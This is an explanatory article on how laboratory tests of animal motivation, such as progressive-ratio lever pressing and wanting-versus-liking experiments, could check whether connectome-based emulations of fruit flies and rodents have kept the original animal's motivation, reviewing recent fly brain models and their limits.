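# Animal motivation tests for brain emulations

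## Wanting, liking and the two ways an emulated animal can go wrong

Psychologists and neuroscientists use standard laboratory tests to measure what an animal wants and likes. A rat presses a lever more and more times for each pellet until it gives up, chooses between two bottles, or returns to the side of a box where it once got sugar. Fruit flies are given smaller versions of these tests. Researchers designed the tests for living animals, mostly to study drugs, hunger and brain damage, but they may also help check whether a software copy of an animal's brain has kept the animal's motivation. Nobody appears to have run the full set on such a copy. Most of the evidence therefore comes from living rats, mice and flies, and predictions about how a copy would perform rest largely on reasoning.

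### Emulation and simulation

Such a copy is called a brain emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from a simulation, following Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation produces the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever its internal workings. An emulation produces those outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics as its target, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

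Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that it was missing. Similarly, a program trained on recordings of a rat at a lever could reproduce its pressing under the recorded conditions. If the rat is hungrier than it ever was in the recordings, or is given a food it has stopped liking, the program has little data from which to predict its behaviour. An emulation should still respond as the rat would, because it is supposed to contain whatever made the rat respond to hunger.

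Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that meets a minimum standard on seven dimensions, including the accuracy of its connections, the share of neurons it includes, its plasticity (change in the strength of synapses with experience) and its neuromodulation (the action of chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole groups of neurons respond). How faithfully the model matches its animal is measured separately, so a model can count as an emulation without being a good one. Neuromodulation matters a great deal for motivation, but they report that most models still leave it out.

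How much detail an emulation needs is still an open question. In an informal poll at the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, participants placed the likely answer between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. On the roadmap's scale, the chemical modulation of neurons first appears one level of detail beyond the spiking network, so an emulation that models only spikes may leave out what a motivation test measures.

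The roadmap's milestones begin with something like the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and go on to an insect or a snail, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal, and finally a human. Animals come first partly because their brains are smaller. By the estimate Sandberg and Bostrom use, a mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain. The animal stages also test the method. If experimenters train an insect before they scan it, they can check whether the copy still has the trained response. Tests on larger mammals would show how well individuality, memory and skills survive, and give a chance to look into safety. The roadmap's standard for a copy of an individual animal is that someone familiar with the animal should be able to recognise it. What an animal goes after, and how hard, is surely a good part of what that person would recognise. Mapping a brain synapse by synapse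 destroys it, so without animal tests the first person copied would be relying on a method whose failures nobody had yet found.

### Wanting, liking and learning

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson divide reward into separate components, which Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, names as wanting, liking and learning. Wanting, or incentive salience, is attraction to a reward or to a cue that predicts it. Animals show it by approaching the reward or cue and working for the reward. Liking is the immediate hedonic reaction to the reward itself. Learning forms associations between a cue or an action and the reward that follows. Hunger raises both wanting and liking, so an emulation with a faulty hunger signal could reproduce both incorrectly.

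Berridge and Robinson often put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from conscious desire. Ordinary wanting has a goal one can state, as *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* (2023) explains. Reward cues trigger "wanting", an urge whose strength depends on what the individual has learned about the cue and on the current state of its dopamine system. This makes the concept usable for rats and for software. One can ask whether a copy's "wanting" matches the original's without first settling whether the copy is conscious.

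The distinction between wanting and liking came from a failed prediction. In the 1980s most researchers, including Berridge and Robinson, thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure signal. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they reacted to a sweet solution in the mouth just as before and could even learn to dislike a sweet taste. Raising dopamine activity made rats pursue food more without liking it more. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015), a review of work on the loss of pleasure, cites a similar finding that animals with too many of one type of dopamine receptor were less willing to work for a reward but showed normal liking reactions.

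Some of the human evidence also suggests that wanting and liking can occur separately. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, rated sugar and milkshakes as just as pleasant as other people did, even when they were apathetic about rewards. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users chose between two buttons, one for saline and one for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They told the experimenter that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

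The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls is the most direct critic of the division between wanting and liking. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that genes specify certain rewards as goals, and that the same specification accounts for both the work an animal does to reach a goal and the emotion it has on reaching it. On this account, evolution need not specify the goal twice. Rolls calls the dissociation of wanting from liking "apparent" and ties wanting, in Berridge and Robinson's sense, to conditioned approach, which is narrower than motivation in general.

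Other disputes come from addiction research. Nora Volkow, George Koob and their colleagues still link low dopamine to a loss of pleasure, which Robinson and Berridge regard as a return to the old view. Habit theorists such as Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins argue that much drug seeking becomes habitual. The usual sign of a habit is that an animal keeps responding for a reward after the experimenter has made the reward worthless, for instance by pairing it with sickness. Robinson and Berridge reply that excessive wanting could also make the animal keep responding, and that addicts who find money and a dealer by a new route each day are hardly acting from habit.

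Rolls's objection seems less serious for emulations than it first looks. The dopamine-depleted rats show that damage can separate wanting from liking, even though he may be right that a healthy animal has one goal and that the two normally occur together. An emulation with missing or badly set neuromodulation is closer to a damaged animal than to a healthy one. The habit argument is a more serious problem, because a copied rat could press a lever at the original's rate out of habit even if it no longer valued the food. The distinction between wanting and liking remains in everyday use. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* (2026) treats them as products of "overlapping but distinct" circuits.

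### The reward circuits of rodents and flies

In rats and mice, the dopamine neurons that matter most here are in the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain. Their fibres run forward to the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain that works closely with the neighbouring ventral pallidum. The lateral hypothalamus interacts with both and lets hunger and fullness alter the value of food. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015) reviews how the regions' roles differ.

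The wanting system is large and robust, and it uses dopamine. Liking depends on a few small "hedonic hotspots". One is in part of the nucleus accumbens. Another is in the rear half of the ventral pallidum and measures about 0.8 cubic millimetres. When experimenters used a drug to stimulate opioid receptors in that rear half, rats showed more liking for sugar and ate more. The same drug reduced both when it was given in the front half. Damage to the rear half turned liking for sugar into disgust.

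Hotspots are hard to copy. Experimenters found them by injecting drugs that act on receptors, but the electron microscopes behind most wiring maps reveal very little about which receptors a synapse carries. A copied rat could therefore have every neuron of a hotspot in place but lack the receptors that make it one. The hotspot's small volume is not the obstacle, since Zanichelli and colleagues report a dense reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

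The corresponding structure in flies, the mushroom body, supports learning about smells. Its Kenyon cells respond to odours and connect to a small group of output neurons, some of which drive approach and others avoidance. Dopamine neurons shift the balance between approach and avoidance by weakening particular connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a model of one fly's nervous system from its connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. The model contains 4,504 Kenyon cells and 104 output neurons. When the equivalent of a dopamine signal weakened the output synapses, the simulated fly switched from approaching an odour to avoiding it.

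In *Behavioral dissection of hunger states in Drosophila*, Weaver, Raju and colleagues (2023) used light to switch off neurons in living flies. They traced feeding beyond bodily need to the PAM cluster of dopamine neurons and the part of the mushroom body it supplies. Their experiments distinguish eating out of need from eating because the food is appealing. This differs from the distinction between wanting and liking, and it would be rash to assume that the rodent scheme applies directly to flies.

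### Motivational and sensorimotor fidelity

Suppose a laboratory trains a rat to press a lever for sugar pellets, scans its brain, and runs the copy in a simulated body and cage. The original would press 60 times for one pellet, but the copy stops after 20.

Perhaps it no longer wants the sugar as much. Then the copy has lost motivational fidelity, which is how closely it matches the original in what it seeks, how much it will pay for it, and how hunger and other states change this. But perhaps the simulated paw is so slow that the session runs out at 20 presses, or the signal from the tongue never reaches the brain and the pellet tastes of nothing. Those are failures of sensorimotor fidelity, the match in what the copy perceives and how it moves. They may lie in the brain-body interface, the rules that turn simulated sensations into neural input and neural output into movement, while the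 copied brain itself is fine. (Slowness is not a clean case, because some researchers treat the speed of movement as itself a sign of motivation.)

The copy may also have forgotten what the lever does. This would be a failure of learned memory, not of wanting or liking, so a tester has to rule it out separately, perhaps by training the copy again. Retraining works only if the copy has enough plasticity to learn.

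The opposite mistake is to see normal behaviour and assume that the emulated brain produced it. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly that follows taste cues to food, stops to groom off virtual dust, walks on and eats. But the walking comes from controllers that developers had already trained to imitate real flies. A handful of neurons in the brain model steer these controllers and set their speed, through mappings that the team chose by hand. The company says that hunger, fullness, learning and other internal changes are largely missing, so presumably this fly would head for sugar just as readily after a large meal. Its smooth walk is no evidence of motivation, and a tester who scored only whether it reached the food would greatly overrate it.

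Scrambling the brain while leaving the body unchanged can show how much the brain contributes. Minnick and colleagues did this with their own model, in which a fixed rule also sets the gait. With the measured wiring, the simulated flies reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas. They reached only 18% when the connections were shuffled so that each neuron kept its number of connections but not its partners, so the gait rule alone cannot explain the success. Replaying the leg commands with the senses off took the flies to only 2% of the sources, so a good set of commands cannot explain it either. The flies needed the wiring, the body and continuous sensory feedback from their surroundings to find the odour.

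Even a simple failure can be hard to explain. In the same model, stimulating the water-sensing neurons does not activate the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, whereas a thirsty living fly extends it to water. The difference could be motivational, since the model lacks thirst, but a weak sensory pathway is at least as likely, because an earlier model of the fly brain also lacked thirst and did respond to water.

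Behaviour always depends on both kinds of fidelity, so matches can mislead as well as mismatches. A copy of the earlier rat that pressed 60 times might want sugar far too much and make 180 attempts for a pellet, but have a body so clumsy that only one attempt in three moves the lever. It would also record 60 presses, matching the rat perfectly on that test even though both its wanting and its movement were wrong.

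## What existing fly and rodent emulations can be tested on

Fruit flies are the obvious animals to start with because researchers have mapped the fly's whole brain synapse by synapse. Several groups run simulated networks built from such maps, and some have attached the networks to simulated bodies. No rat or mouse model is nearly as complete. Even the fly models are emulations only in a loose sense, because they copy the wiring but leave out most neuromodulation.

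### How a wiring diagram becomes spikes

Much of the fly work builds on the model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). It represents each of the 127,400 proofread neurons in the FlyWire connectome of an adult female fly's brain as the same simple unit, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. This unit adds up its input, leaks charge over time, and fires a spike when its voltage crosses a threshold.

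Every connection has a weight, which is the number of synapses in it multiplied by 0.275 millivolts. The weight is positive if the sending neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. Software predicts which, from the transmitter that the neuron appears to release. When a neuron fires, its weight is added 1.8 milliseconds later to the receiving neuron's synaptic input, g. The input and the receiving neuron's voltage, v, then follow two equations, with time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts:

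dg/dt = −g / 5

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

The input fades over about 5 milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back towards its resting value of −52 millivolts over about 20 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

Solving the equations shows that one incoming spike raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most 16% of the connection's weight, so a single connection would need about 160 synapses to make its target fire. The average connection in the fly that Minnick and colleagues modelled has about three. A neuron therefore fires only when many spikes reach it close together.

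Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the synaptic strength of 0.275, and took the others from earlier recordings and models of flies. They chose 0.275 so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 Hz would drive a feeding motor neuron at roughly 80% of its maximum, so the model's feeding response to sugar is expected. The informative results concern which neurons carry the signal, and these hold up fairly well when synaptic strength changes. The model's accuracy fell from 91% to 88% with synapses 30% stronger and to 85% with synapses 30% weaker.

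### What the feeding test measured

The test makes the model's taste neurons at the tip of the proboscis fire at rates from 10 to 200 Hz, then measures the firing rate of MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis when a hungry fly tastes sugar. In the model, 45 neurons respond at the lowest rate and 455 at the highest. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights, simulated sugar taste activated MN9 in 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the real weights.

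In the model, bitter input suppressed the response, as it does in living flies. The model also predicted that a poorly understood class of taste neurons, Ir94e, would hold back feeding. When these neurons were switched on with light in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar solution but not to strong, as the model had predicted. Both results depend on treating glutamate as an inhibitory transmitter. The suppression disappeared when glutamate was made excitatory in the model.

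The model's accuracy is reported as both 91% and 95%. Overall, 91% of its 164 predictions agreed with experiments on living flies. The 95% probably comes from a subset of those experiments, which activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, to see whether the fly lifted its proboscis. The model predicted 101 of the results correctly. Only 14 of the types made the proboscis lift, so a model that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87%, which makes the 95% less impressive. The model correctly identified ten of the 14. Excluding these experiments, its overall accuracy is 84%.

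These predictions are about which neurons a stimulus reaches and which neurons produce a movement. They test sensorimotor fidelity, and a model could score highly on them without having any motivation. The model has no internal state and no neuromodulation. It treats dopamine neurons as ordinary excitatory cells, so their firing pushes other neurons towards a spike but does not change how those neurons respond or learn. Every neuron is silent until something drives it, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect.

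Two of the model's errors show the effects of these omissions. In living flies, activating a cell type named Phantom extends the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect. Another type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in the fly but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it works through a neuropeptide, a small protein that acts more slowly and widely than an ordinary transmitter. When they blocked neuropeptide processing in Usnea, the flies fed as if Usnea had been silenced entirely.

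Hunger would be easy to fake in this model. According to Shiu and colleagues, hunger in living flies acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few neurons they contact. A modeller could turn up the firing of those neurons to imitate a missed meal, and the proboscis would respond more readily. But the modeller would have chosen the size of the effect, so a test of the model's hunger would only measure that choice.

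MN9 activity can be a misleading measure of an emulated fly's appetite. Minnick and colleagues ran a second female's connectome with the same settings, and sugar drove MN9 at only 1.9 Hz when the taste neurons fired at 200 Hz. When they fired at 100 Hz or below, MN9 did not respond. Adding a little random background activity, which a living brain always has, cut the 1.9 Hz response to 0.35 Hz. The weak response is more likely due to gaps in the connectome than to a lack of appetite for sugar, since automated synapse detection can miss some kinds of connection.

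### Eon's fly, from sugar to movement

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu is now head of engineering, showed this brain model running in NeuroMechFly, a published fly body model with 87 joints that moves in a physics simulator. When the body's legs or proboscis touch virtual sugar, software activates the matching taste neurons in the brain model, and activity spreads through the network for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.

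The software then reads a few output neurons. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. One called oDN1 sets forward speed, and DNa01 and DNa02 control steering. MN9 triggers feeding. The pre-trained controllers use these readings to move the body for 15 milliseconds, and whatever the body then touches becomes the next input. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, so Eon's interface uses a tiny part of the brain's output. The company acknowledges that updating every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. It added a separate model of the fly's visual system but calls that model's activity "somewhat decorative", because it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

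So the brain model has some influence on the body, but nothing in it would make the body feed or move more at one time than at another. Eon lists internal states such as hunger, arousal and mating state as largely missing, along with plasticity and hormonal changes.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that a convincing walk reveals little about the brain behind it. *The digital sphinx* (2026) joins a fly's body to the 302-neuron connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs. The team fed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through a random projection. They then trained an artificial neural network, the decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. They rewarded the decoder for matching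 the recorded movements of real flies, and the resulting model walked like a fly.

In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus argued that any random network might produce a walking fly if attached to NeuroMechFly in this way, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show that its own model did better. Shiu partly agreed. He said it was fair to call the fly "not a full blown copy" and suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

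The sphinx is a useful warning, but the experiment is limited. One reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked the team to replace the worm's wiring with a shuffled or random network, the obvious test of whether the wiring contributed anything. Two other reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder may have used a real rhythm. One of them doubted that the method would work as well for behaviour such as visual navigation.

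Lever pressing is also rhythmic, so a decoder trained on recordings of a rat at a lever could probably produce the presses from almost any brain. With enough recordings, it might also learn when to stop. Experimenters should therefore not train the brain-body interface on the behaviour they want to test. The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila*, which uses the fly connectome as the layout of a network for controlling walking and turning. Minnick and colleagues avoided the problem by writing two fixed rules for the interface and training nothing, though this left them with a cruder body.

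Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes a related objection, that Eon's body hides the brain's mistakes. A controller that can already balance and step can turn a badly timed signal, or even random noise, into something that looks like walking. The setting also helped, since there may have been only one correct action at each point in the demonstration. Carboncopies wants modellers to check that the network's neurons fire in the same patterns and sequences as a living fly's, including when the fly is not performing a task.

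Eon conceded much of this in its own account, which describes the fly as "a research platform and a demonstration platform". The company says its results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. It defends the model as a way to compare brain-body interfaces and make the problem of embodied emulation concrete. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it does not justify the word "uploaded", which Eon used when it announced the fly and which drew most of the criticism.

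The full check that Carboncopies asks for is not yet possible for motivation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method yet records single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, so there is no complete record to compare a copy with. But Carboncopies also asks whether a copy changes with its internal state as the animal does. Feeding and effort tests can examine this through behavior, by giving the animal and the copy the same task when hungry and when full.

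### The male fly map and the September demonstrations

On 3 September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus, Google Research and their collaborators published a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Cell*. According to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026), it has 125 million synaptic connections and is the largest brain map yet by number of neurons. An earlier version of the *Cell* paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Because the nerve cord contains the motor neurons of the legs, a modeller can follow a signal from the senses to the muscles and has to invent less of the pathway between them.

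The map also shows how far a fly of one sex can stand in for the other. Compared with a female brain, the male brain has 262 types of neuron that the female lacks and is missing 69 that she has. Another 114 types differ between the sexes. These differences are mostly in the higher brain centres, while the sensory and motor neurons are largely the same. A test of how hard a fly will work for a mate needs a copy of the right sex. A sugar test probably depends less on sex, though tests on living male and female flies would have to confirm that.

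For tests that involve eating, the female brain-and-nerve-cord map used by Minnick and colleagues may be the better starting point. Its makers identified which muscles and organs the neurons connect to, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. They found that most neurons controlling a body part receive their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part, with weaker influence from the brain. For example, sensory cells in the pharynx have the greatest influence on the pharynx's own motor neurons. An emulation that models the brain very well but the throat crudely might therefore drink the wrong amount for reasons unrelated to motivation.

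Within days, hobbyists had connected the male map to video games. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) reports that Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, put it in *Minecraft*, where game events serve as input to the model and its activity influences whether the fly flies, grooms or looks for food. In a version of *Doom*, damage to the player triggers a reinforcement signal in two dopamine cells, according to a developer quoted in PCWPlus' *A Google lemodellezte egy gyümölcslégy agyát, és tudjátok, mit csinál most?*.

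These demonstrations include food seeking and punishment, which motivation tests look for, but most have no full loop from sensation to movement, concluded Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* after reviewing those whose source code he could find. The fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* was overtrained on a single track and makes little use of what it sees. Other projects train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or train the connectome itself, so the measured wiring hardly matters. In the *Minecraft* fly, a programmer designed the link between neural activity and looking for food, so counting how often it goes to eat would reveal little about the animal whose brain was mapped.

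### Models that learn from dopamine

Learning has come further than hunger. In autumn 2026 two whole-brain models appeared with dopamine-gated plasticity, meaning that synapses change when dopamine arrives.

Minnick and colleagues' simulated flies switched from approaching an odour to avoiding it after training that paired the odour with a dopamine signal. At first, flies that received the dopamine signal alone also avoided the odour, so the switch was not due to learning about the odour. With the wiring exactly as mapped, about two thirds of the Kenyon cells fired even without an odour, so dopamine weakened their output synapses whether or not the fly was smelling anything. Minnick and colleagues then reduced one class of synapse in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell, to 15% of its strength, and most Kenyon cells stopped firing when there was no odour. After that, none of the 20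 flies trained with odour and dopamine together reached the odour source, while all 20 that received dopamine alone did.

Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added learning to the Shiu model. Each time an odour and dopamine arrive together, every synapse from a Kenyon cell to an output neuron that drives approach weakens by

Δw = η × e × d × w₀

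Here e is the Kenyon cell's firing rate, d is the dopamine neurons' firing rate, w₀ is the synapse's original weight and η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. The learning is specific to one odour because a Kenyon cell that the odour does not activate has an e of zero, so its synapses keep their strength.

After 30 pairings, the response of the approach neurons to the punished odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 Hz. The balance between avoidance and approach shifted by 11.05 Hz for that odour and by 1.43 Hz for an unpunished one. The trained model then learned about a second odour 85.5% as strongly as an untrained one. Asis also tried a rule under which dopamine that comes before the odour strengthens the synapse again. With this rule, a simulated walking fly learned and unlearned its avoidance through four cycles. With weakening alone, the fly stayed slow after the first cycle.

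Asis had to intervene substantially to get these results. To stop all odours from producing the same response, he reversed the sign of 44 neurons in the antennal lobe and multiplied the weights into the Kenyon cells by eight. The model has no sensors for pain, so he delivered punishment by firing 12 dopamine neurons directly. The results come from five runs of one simulated brain with different random noise, so they don't measure how flies differ from one another.

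Asis's most important result for motivation testing is that none of the model's 307 PAM neurons fired when he gave it sugar. These dopamine neurons signal reward. In living flies, Weaver and colleagues traced eating beyond bodily need to the cluster that contains them. A copy like this could keep extending its proboscis to sugar without ever learning to return to where the sugar was.

The failure may not be final. Asis cites a 2026 study in which Christie and colleagues ran the same model with synapses about 40% stronger and high rates of sugar input, and roughly 200 of the PAM neurons responded. When he repeated their protocol, at most 17 did. He suspects that a setting their paper does not specify explains the difference. Whether sugar is rewarding to this fly seems to depend on settings that nobody chose with reward in mind, since Shiu and colleagues set the strength of the synapses to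 reproduce a feeding reflex.

A modeller who keeps adjusting a model until it learns will tend to settle on values that living flies probably do not have. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) tested a mushroom-body model under many settings for properties that a connectome does not record. Imaging of living flies suggests that α′β′ Kenyon cells make up about 44% of the Kenyon cells that respond to an odour. But when their share was above 17.7% in the model with real wiring, only 26 of 105 settings met the criterion for learning. Either the model lacks something it needs to learn at realistic values, or the imaging estimate is wrong.

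Neither Minnick's model nor Asis's has a hunger signal, so a starved copy and a full one would head for the same odour equally fast. In both models, dopamine changes how the fly responds to an odour next time but doesn't affect how keenly it pursues one now. Laboratory tests of motivation detect both learned preference and current need, and the fly models have begun to reproduce only learned preference.

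### Mice and rats

Rodent research has produced impressive components of an emulation, but they cannot yet be combined. The dense map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain covers only cortex and omits the midbrain, nucleus accumbens, ventral pallidum and hypothalamus. So it could help emulate part of a mouse's sensory processing, but not the motivation that makes a mouse cross a cage for food.

Computing power is less scarce than data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe feasibility studies on large clusters of graphics processors that approached the scale of a human brain, though with simplified neurons. For mammals, the main hardware limits are now memory and communication speed between processors. Experimenters can record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but they very rarely have both the activity and the wiring of the same animal, and wiring maps usually lack molecular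 labels. A large cortical simulation can therefore run well without reproducing the brain of any particular mouse.

The most lifelike rat in software is the "virtual rodent", described in *Nature* in 2024, a simulated rat body controlled by an artificial neural network rather than a copied brain. Its developers trained the network to imitate the recorded movements of real rats, and the network's internal activity predicted the structure of activity in the rats' brains across many behaviours. This makes it a strong model of movement and a promising body for a future emulation. It is still a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, because its training rewarded it only for moving as the recorded rats had moved.

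### What each test needs from a model

Four requirements recur across the tests. A model needs hunger if the test is to separate appetite from reflex, and plasticity if the animal has to learn during the test. If the animal can fill up, the model needs a gut, or at least a running total of what it has eaten that feeds back into hunger. If the test requires effort, the model needs a body that tires, because otherwise it can press a lever all day without strain.

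In a progressive-ratio test, an animal must press a lever more times for each successive pellet. A sucrose preference test lets it choose between sugar water and plain water, and conditioned place preference tests whether it returns to the side of a box where it was rewarded. In effort-based choice, the animal can work for a preferred food or eat a plainer one for free. Licking patterns and taste reactions record its response to the taste itself. In sign-tracking, it learns to approach a cue that predicts a reward.

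Existing fly models can be tested on proboscis extension, but only as a reflex. They can also learn to avoid a punished odour, which is close to the reverse of place preference. The requirements in the table are inferences from how the tests work in living animals.

| Test | Hunger | Plasticity | A gut | A body that tires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proboscis extension to sugar (flies) | Yes, to tell appetite from reflex | No | No | No |
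| Progressive ratio | Yes | Yes, unless the scan preserves the training | Yes, because the rewards are filling | Yes |
| Effort-based choice | Yes | Yes, unless the scan preserves the training | Yes, because the free food is filling | Yes |
| Sucrose preference | Yes, to see whether need changes the choice | A little, to learn which bottle holds the sugar | Yes, over hours of drinking | No |
| Licking patterns and taste reactions | Yes, to check that hunger raises liking | No, for inborn reactions | Only over a whole meal | Hardly |
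| Conditioned place preference | Yes, if the reward is food | Yes | Only if digested nutrients add to the reward | No |
| Sign-tracking | Yes, if the reward is food | Yes | Hardly, because the rewards are small | No |

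## Progressive-ratio schedules and the breakpoint

A progressive-ratio schedule requires an animal to make more responses for each reward than for the one before. Hodos introduced the test in *Progressive ratio as a measure of reward strength* (1961). He trained four rats to press a lever and raised the number of presses required by a fixed amount after every reward. He also varied the reward's concentration, its volume and the rats' level of deprivation. The number of presses in the last run a rat completed was related to all three. Researchers now call this number the breakpoint, and they have measured it in mice, pigeons, monkeys and people as well as rats.

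### From the first press to the breakpoint

Training takes days or weeks. Hailwood, Heath and colleagues (2018), in *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation*, trained 24 hungry male rats to touch a white square on a screen. At first a touch earned three pellets, and a rat that did nothing for 30 seconds got one pellet anyway. Next the rats had to touch once per pellet until they could earn 100 pellets in 45 minutes, and then five times per pellet to the same standard. The number of touches required per pellet began to rise within a session only after that.

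For half the rats it rose by four touches each time (1, 5, 9, 13 and so on). The other half worked on an exponential schedule, which many laboratories use and usually credit to Richardson and Roberts (1996):

requirement = 5e^(0.2n) − 5, rounded to the nearest whole number

Here n is the pellet's position in the session. The first pellet requires 5 × 1.221 − 5 = 1.1 presses, rounded to 1, and the tenth requires 5 × 7.389 − 5 = 31.9, rounded to 32. The first ten pellets require 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 20, 25 and 32 presses. The next eight require 40, 50, 62, 77, 95, 118, 145 and 178, each roughly a quarter more than the last. A rat that earns its fifteenth pellet has pressed 95 times for that pellet and 450 times in all. If it stops before completing the 118 presses for the sixteenth, its breakpoint is 95.

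Some laboratories define the breakpoint differently. In *Assessing reward preference using operant behavior in male and female mice* (2023), it is the number of requirements completed, so the same animal would score 15. The definition affects how much a copy appears to differ from its original. A drop from 95 presses to 50 is 47%, but the same drop measured in completed requirements is from 15 to 12, or 20%.

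The same breakpoint can also take very different amounts of work to reach. Reaching 93 on the schedule that rises by four takes 1,128 touches, about two and a half times as many as reaching 95 on the exponential one. Even so, the two groups of rats in the touchscreen experiment had almost the same average breakpoint. The number of touches required for the next pellet may matter more to a rat than the work it has already done, though the 45-minute limit on sessions also lowered some scores.

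### What raises and lowers the breakpoint

Hunger raises breakpoints. In *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule*, Olarte-Sánchez, Valencia-Torres and colleagues (2015) kept 24 female rats at 80% of their normal weight and let them work for drops of sugar solution or corn oil. When the rats later had free access to chow, their breakpoints fell for both rewards. All the rats were tested hungry first, but practice is unlikely to explain the fall because it tends to raise breakpoints.

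The hungry rats worked longer, but hunger did not change their minimum time per press, which the team estimated with a mathematical model that splits performance into motivational and motor parts. Breakpoints varied widely between rats. On control days, the hungry rats working for sugar had an average breakpoint of 163, with a standard deviation of about 134. A copy that scored 100 would therefore look normal for a rat but could still be far from the score of the rat it came from.

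A meal just before the test lowers the breakpoint, as free feeding does. When Hailwood's team gave rats an hour with their usual chow before a session, breakpoints fell on both schedules. Increasing the reward from one pellet to three raised them. Skjoldager and colleagues had reported both effects in 1993. The larger reward did not change how much the rats moved around the chamber, so a general increase in activity is unlikely to explain the higher breakpoints.

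Results from dopamine drugs are harder to interpret. Raclopride, which blocks one family of dopamine receptors, lowered breakpoints in the touchscreen test, and amphetamine, which raises dopamine activity, increased them. But on the schedule that rose by four, rats on the higher dose of raclopride also visited the food tray less often and touched blank parts of the screen about half as much. On the exponential schedule, the higher dose of amphetamine increased visits to the food tray by about half. These drugs seem to change how active a rat is in general, so a change in breakpoint alone is not enough to show that the rat wants the pellet more or less.

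Depleting dopamine in the nucleus accumbens raises the same problem. Salamone, Aberman and colleagues (1998) timed rats' lever presses and found that rats with this depletion left longer gaps between presses. Rats that had eaten beforehand, or whose presses no longer earned anything, showed a different pattern. The team concluded that the depletion had not made food less rewarding. In their view, accumbens dopamine supports fast, energetic responding, which involves both movement and motivation.

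Breakpoints also depend on factors that have little to do with how much the animal wants the reward. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues cite Skjoldager's experiments and a 1998 study by Aberman and colleagues for the finding that breakpoints change with the response requirement. A stiffer lever, for instance, makes a rat work harder for every pellet, however hungry it is. The lever in the sugar and corn oil experiment needed a force of about 0.2 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 grams, while Hailwood's touchscreen used infrared beams and needed no force. The simulated cage therefore has to copy the original's lever as well as its schedule.

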